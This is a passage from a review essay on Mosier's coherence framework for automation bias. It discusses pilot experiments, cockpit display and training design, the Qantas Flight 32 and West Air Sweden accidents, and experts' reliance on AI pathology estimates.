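Only the 2007 study of diagnosis started from the idea of coherence and set out to measure part of it. The researchers in the 1998 experiments explained their results mainly in terms of vigilance and mental shortcuts, and Mosier later used those results to support her argument about coherence. The 2012 report describes the extra checking by accountable students as "more vigilant and coherent decision processes", although the researchers had counted how often the students verified information.

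This rereading is legitimate, but other theories explain the same results. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the research and proposed a model based on attention. They found that people monitor automation poorly when they have several tasks at once and manual work competes for their attention. This fits Skitka's students, who had to follow a target with a joystick throughout. According to this model, people miss errors because their attention is on something else, whether or not they are thinking intuitively.

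The experiments also did not test the weakest step in Mosier's argument, the link between coherence and accuracy. Skitka's students knew that their gauges were always right, so checking the aid against the gauges was bound to lead to the correct answer. An experiment in which several instruments sometimes shared a fault would show whether people can tell when agreement among instruments is misleading.

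The error rates are a poor guide to how often pilots make such mistakes on real flights. Simulations put several failures into a short session, while a pilot may fly for years without seeing a false fire alert. Participants may also check more than usual because they expect trouble, or less because they know nobody can be hurt.

To isolate the value of consistency, researchers would need to give two groups of pilots the same readings and the same time, and ask only one group to compare the readings with one another. If that group made better diagnoses, thoroughness could not explain the difference.

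## What the framework asks of displays, training and decision aids

Aircraft designers have long preferred pictures to numbers. An attitude indicator shows a small pair of wings tilting against a horizon instead of giving the bank angle in degrees, and collision warnings use shapes that change colour. Pilots can read such displays at a glance, but Mosier argued in 2009 that this ease is also the danger, because the mode-dependent data behind the picture still need analysis. David Woods, who studies how people work with complex systems, had described the problem as "apparent simplicity, real complexity", and Mosier added "apparent intuitiveness, real analysis".

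In their 2012 report, Mosier and colleagues describe a graph whose two axes both run from 0 to 100. A score of 70 might be dangerous on one axis and normal on the other, so a pilot who judges by the position of the point could miss the danger. They suggest marking the normal range on each axis with a coloured band. The bands are pictorial too, so the fault must lie in leaving out context rather than in using pictures.

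Mosier's later advice is more balanced. In *Autonomous, Context-Sensitive, Task Management Systems and Decision Support Tools I*, a NASA report on future cockpit aids, Mosier, Fischer and colleagues (2017) recommend matching the format of information to the thinking the task requires. Pilots should be able to understand pictures and symbols without analysis, and designers should avoid text and numbers where pilots have to recognise something quickly.

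### Showing evidence and conflicts

In 2009 Mosier asked designers to build systems that are accurate and that people can check for coherence. This advice is more specific in the 2012 report. A decision aid should show pilots how it reached a recommendation and where to find the data behind it. It should also point out missing or contradictory information and help pilots work out whether all the information fits a particular diagnosis.

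*Solving the brittleness problem* (Mohrmann, 2026) describes a crash in which a display hid a conflict between readings. A West Air Sweden jet was cruising at night when one of its attitude reference systems failed, and the left-hand display wrongly showed the nose rising fast. A message briefly indicated that the left and right displays showed different pitch angles. When the false angle passed a certain limit, the display removed less essential items, including that message, and added an instruction to push the nose down. The captain did so, and the aircraft hit the ground less than two minutes later.

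Removing clutter from displays is usually sensible, and Mosier and colleagues cite evidence that uncluttered displays help operators respond and notice threats. But their advice on conflicting information implies that a message that instruments disagree should be among the last things removed.

They also want aids to support *metacognition*, people's awareness and control of their own thinking. An aid might prompt a pilot to look for contrary evidence or consider the consequences of an action. In one design they cite, by Guerlain and colleagues, the person makes a diagnosis first and the computer then checks it, so the computer's answer doesn't shape the person's first impression.

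But prompts do not always work. The word "Verify" made no difference in Skitka's student experiment, and two studies in the 2012 report suggest other limits. Lehner and colleagues asked people to list competing hypotheses and the evidence for each in a matrix. This reduced the tendency to favour confirming evidence, but only among participants with no experience of intelligence analysis. Sanna and colleagues found that imagining two other ways an event could have turned out reduced hindsight bias, but trying to imagine ten made it worse, apparently because people took the difficulty as a sign that the outcome had been inevitable. A cockpit prompt should therefore probably ask for one or two specific checks.

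Explaining a recommendation may not improve decisions either. Mosier and colleagues describe a 2015 study by Dorneich and colleagues in which an aid's explanations affected how much pilots trusted it and how aware they felt of what it was doing, but not the quality of their decisions.

### Teaching how systems work

Charles Billings, whose work on cockpit automation Mosier often cites, wanted pilots to learn how systems work as well as how to operate them. A pilot who doesn't understand a computer's normal behaviour will struggle to notice a subtle failure. Mosier and colleagues agree, and criticise training that gives pilots recipes for using the automation without explaining its principles or when to use each function. Such training could explain why some pilots looked at an inappropriate mode and did not recognise it.

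They cite a study by Casner in which students at a professional pilot academy took 18 hours of classroom instruction on the concepts behind cockpit automation. The students' average scores on a written exam and a simulator check flight were between 82 and 91 percent. Pilots can evidently learn this material, but good scores at the end of a course do not show that they will catch a rare mode error years later.

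In another programme, Cohen, Freeman and Thompson taught army commanders to check their assessment of a situation by explaining it, judging how reliable the explanation was and considering alternatives. The training improved their assessments of the battlefield. Such checking is close to what Mosier means by practising coherence, though a commander's evidence is much less certain than a cockpit reading.

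Trainers can also let people experience automation failures. In research that Mosier and colleagues cite, participants who had seen the automation fail during training were less complacent than those who had only heard that it was imperfect. A simulated failure may offset the habits that pilots form over years with reliable equipment.

### Aids that diagnose and aids that recommend

Mosier and Ute Fischer distinguish the *front end* of a decision, in which people find information and work out what is happening, from the *back end*, in which they choose and carry out a response. They think automation is most useful at the front end. If an aid goes straight to a recommendation, pilots may act on it without understanding the problem, and will then be less able to notice if the recommendation is wrong.

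Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection Under Time Pressure and Uncertainty*, tested this distinction with 27 pilots. Nine pilots had a *status display*, which showed where ice was building up on the aircraft. Nine had a *command display*, which told them what to do about it, and nine had neither. Each pilot flew 20 simulated approaches in which the aircraft met icing. The researchers varied whether the aid was accurate, whether the icing condition was familiar, when the ice appeared and whether the autopilot was on.

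Pilots with either display did better than those with no aid when the display was accurate, and worse when it was inaccurate. The harm was greater with the command display, and also when the icing was unfamiliar. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be the better choice in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable.

The result supports Mosier's preference, though each group had only nine pilots. It also shows the limits of that preference, since pilots can trust a wrong diagnosis just as they can trust a wrong instruction. In an air traffic control task that Mosier and colleagues describe, people performed better when automation only gathered information than when it also combined and analysed it. Mosier and colleagues still recommend automated support for both gathering and analysis. But an aid that merges the evidence into a finished diagnosis may discourage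 checking much as a command does.

### Qantas Flight 32

On 4 November 2010, an engine on a Qantas Airbus A380 broke apart as the aircraft climbed out of Singapore. Debris damaged the hydraulics, electrics, fuel system and flight controls. The aircraft's monitoring system, ECAM, lists faults and the actions the crew should take for each one. According to Mohrmann, it displayed 53 faults, whereas a training scenario that proficient crews find challenging may have two or three.

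The crew dealt with alerts for more than 90 minutes. Mosier and colleagues report that ECAM often directed them to repeat actions they had already carried out, while a fuel leak made the aircraft increasingly unbalanced. ECAM could not adapt its instructions to the overall situation. The crew could not develop a workable plan until they set aside the remaining instructions and asked what was still working. They landed safely.

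This moved the crew from following commands to making a diagnosis, and it also made the problem smaller. Checking every pair of the 53 faults would take 1,378 comparisons, but to plan a landing the crew mainly needed to know what still worked for steering, slowing down and stopping.

The case doesn't show that crews should generally ignore prescribed actions. Mohrmann thinks working through the procedures helped the Qantas crew understand the aircraft's condition. They also had time and three additional experienced crew members on board. The 2017 report describes an opposite case, a 2007 engine fire on American Airlines Flight 1400. That crew interrupted the fire checklist several times to do other things and shut off fuel to the burning engine late. Investigators concluded that the delay contributed to the failures that followed.

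### Making inconsistency visible

Kim Vicente and Jens Rasmussen's *ecological interface design* takes a different approach to complex displays. It makes the constraints of a system directly visible, so that operators can see when something violates them. For example, if 10 litres of water a minute flow into a tank and 6 flow out, the volume should rise by 4 litres a minute. With three separate gauges, an operator has to do the subtraction and compare the answer with the change in volume. A display could instead draw the expected and measured volumes as two lines. If the lines separate, the tank is leaking or a sensor is wrong.

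The operator has checked the data for consistency, as Mosier wants, but by eye. This contradicts her claim that coherence in electronic systems requires analysis from the user. The designer does much of the necessary analysis in advance by working out which quantities should agree. Vicente and Rasmussen's approach also fits Hammond's scheme, in which intuition can serve coherence as well as correspondence.

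The same idea could have helped at Strasbourg. At the 150 knots assumed earlier, an aircraft would lose about 1,050 feet over three nautical miles on the planned slope, but about 3,960 feet if it descended at 3,300 feet per minute. A pilot looking at a side view of both paths would see the gap long before working out what "–33" meant.

Robert Patterson argued in 2017 that models of human-automation interaction should make intuitive cognition central, because people do most of their reasoning intuitively. Mosier also expects pilots to read displays intuitively, but she treats this as a tendency designers and trainers must counter. Patterson's argument implies instead that designs that depend on sustained analysis will often fail.

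*Operational Use of Flight Path Management Systems* (2013), a report by an industry working group that advised the US aviation regulator, calls for better training in the short term, as Mosier does. In the longer term it proposes making the automation itself less complex, with fewer and simpler autopilot modes and logic that supports pilots' "intuitive interpretation of failures and reversions". Having fewer modes would reduce the chance of being in the wrong one, for example during descent.

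Some evidence in the 2012 report also favours graphics. In a study by Cook and Smallman, experienced naval intelligence analysts considered more evidence against a suggested explanation when they saw the evidence graphically than when they read it as text. The researchers thought the graphics kept the conflicting evidence in view. The graphics thus encouraged the kind of checking that Mosier associates with analysis.

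These researchers agree that a display should not hide how a system works, but they disagree about what pilots should have to do with the information. Mosier and colleagues maintain that pilots must interpret even graphic data analytically. Vicente and Rasmussen's approach seems better when designers can identify the important relationships beforehand. Mosier's advice matters more when designers have missed a relationship or the data behind the display are wrong.

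### The cost of checking

In 2009 Mosier described the risk of overloading people with analysis as perhaps the most important question for research.

Suppose one in 10,000 automated readings is misleading and each takes five seconds to check. On average, a pilot would spend nearly 14 hours on checks for every error found. That may be worthwhile if the error could destroy the aircraft, but people understandably stop checking. Some researchers have proposed that people should monitor a system only as often as its reliability warrants. Mosier and colleagues reply that with modern aircraft this would mean almost no monitoring.

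Transparent displays also take more time to use. Letsu-Dake and colleagues compared three displays for a manoeuvre on ocean routes. Pilots made correct decisions with the most automated display, which revealed the least about its workings, and they finished faster and reported less workload than with the other two. They also preferred automated displays. This does not show how they would cope if the automation were wrong, but most flights are routine, and pilots would have to do the extra work on every flight.

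Mohrmann proposes a way to combine procedures with deeper analysis. Crews would first assume that they might not understand the situation, then switch to the standard procedure once the situation was clear. They could enter a holding pattern to gain time to think, though a crew 45 seconds from a mountain cannot do this. Mohrmann supports the proposal by reinterpreting accidents and does not test it.

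It seems sensible to concentrate checks on moments when an error is likely and dangerous, such as a mode change before a descent. Designers could then make those few checks quick and hard to miss.

### AI aids that can only estimate

Mosier claimed in 2009 that her argument applies to any high-technology setting constrained by the physical world, and she named medicine among the fields that technology was changing. However, her argument depends on highly reliable instruments, and many AI systems can only estimate. A system that examines images of tissue samples may be accurate on one image and far off on the next, even though no component has failed.

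In Brunswik's terms, the output of an AI decision aid is a fallible cue with an ecological validity below 1.0. A doctor using the aid must decide how much weight to give its output, which is a problem of correspondence. Checking for consistency can show that the AI and the doctor disagree, but not which of them is right.

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) studied how experts handle such advice. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. At least two weeks later, the experts judged the same images again with help from an AI system. In each round, half of the images had a ten-second time limit. The AI was a working system whose estimates were highly accurate for about half of the images and substantially wrong for many others.

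The researchers measured automation bias by counting the cases in which an expert first put an image on the correct side of a threshold and then followed the AI to the wrong side. The threshold was 25% tumour cells, which matters for a type of DNA test. This happened in 38 of 560 judgments, or about 7%. In another 29, an expert followed the AI from a wrong answer to a correct one.

| Result | No time limit | Ten-second limit |
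|---|---|---|
| Average error without AI (percentage points) | 13.55 | 15.29 |
| Average error with AI (percentage points) | 11.74 | 12.23 |
| Correct judgments overturned by wrong advice | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those overturned cases | 19.42 | 27.79 |
| Weight of the expert's own first estimate | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Weight of the AI's estimate | 0.41 | 0.48 |

The AI reduced the experts' average error, but more of these switches across the threshold were harmful than helpful. So the aid's benefit depends partly on whether a doctor needs a close estimate or a correct decision about the test. Time pressure did not make harmful switches more common. The errors in those cases were larger under time pressure, but with only 19 cases in each condition, the difference could be due to chance.

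The 7% figure is a share of all judgments, including the many in which the AI was right or the expert was already wrong, so the rate must be higher among cases where wrong advice could do this harm. But the experts did not make a second set of estimates without AI. Their estimates were typically off by more than 13 percentage points, so some would probably have crossed the threshold on a second attempt even without AI advice.

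The experts in Rosbach and colleagues' study were not necessarily wrong to give the AI's advice weight, though the researchers describe this as anchoring. Averaging two equally accurate estimates with independent errors reduces the typical error by about 30%. The problem is giving good and bad advice similar weight. The experts relied less on the AI when its advice was poor, but that advice still influenced them.

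This happened even though the AI displayed the cells it had detected and example images to explain its reasoning, so the system at least partly followed Mosier's advice to expose the data behind a recommendation. The experiment had no version without explanations, so it cannot show whether they helped. More experienced experts relied less on the AI, whereas more experienced pilots had shown more automation bias. This may be because pathologists gain more practice in judging for themselves, while pilots gain years of experience with automation that is nearly always right.

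Hora de Carvalho (2024), in *Evaluating Front-end & Back-end of Human Automation Interaction Applications*, draws on Mosier's chapter in *The Oxford Handbook of Cognitive Engineering* to propose a benchmark for systems that people use together with automation. One idea is to use Hammond's cognitive continuum to measure whether an interface encourages intuition or analysis. The benchmark is hypothetical, so it provides no evidence yet that the framework works for AI. Hora de Carvalho uses "front end" for the user interface and "back end" for the underlying software, while Mosier uses these terms for phases of human decision-making, so a good score for the interface would not necessarily mean that its users diagnose problems well.

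Mohrmann expects AI to make cockpits harder to understand, which would make Mosier's concern about hidden processes more pressing. Several of Mosier's remedies do not depend on near-perfect instruments. People using an AI aid still benefit from seeing contrary evidence and from making their own diagnosis first. Mosier and colleagues also want automation to show what it cannot sense and which of its data may be invalid.

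Her claim that coherence leads to accuracy is harder to apply to AI systems, because two systems that learned from the same data may share their errors, as two cockpit displays fed by one sensor can. Suppose each answers a yes-or-no question correctly 90% of the time. When they agree, they are right about 99% of the time if their errors are independent, but only 90% if their errors are identical. Users would therefore need to know how independent the systems' errors are, as well as how accurate each system has been on similar cases.
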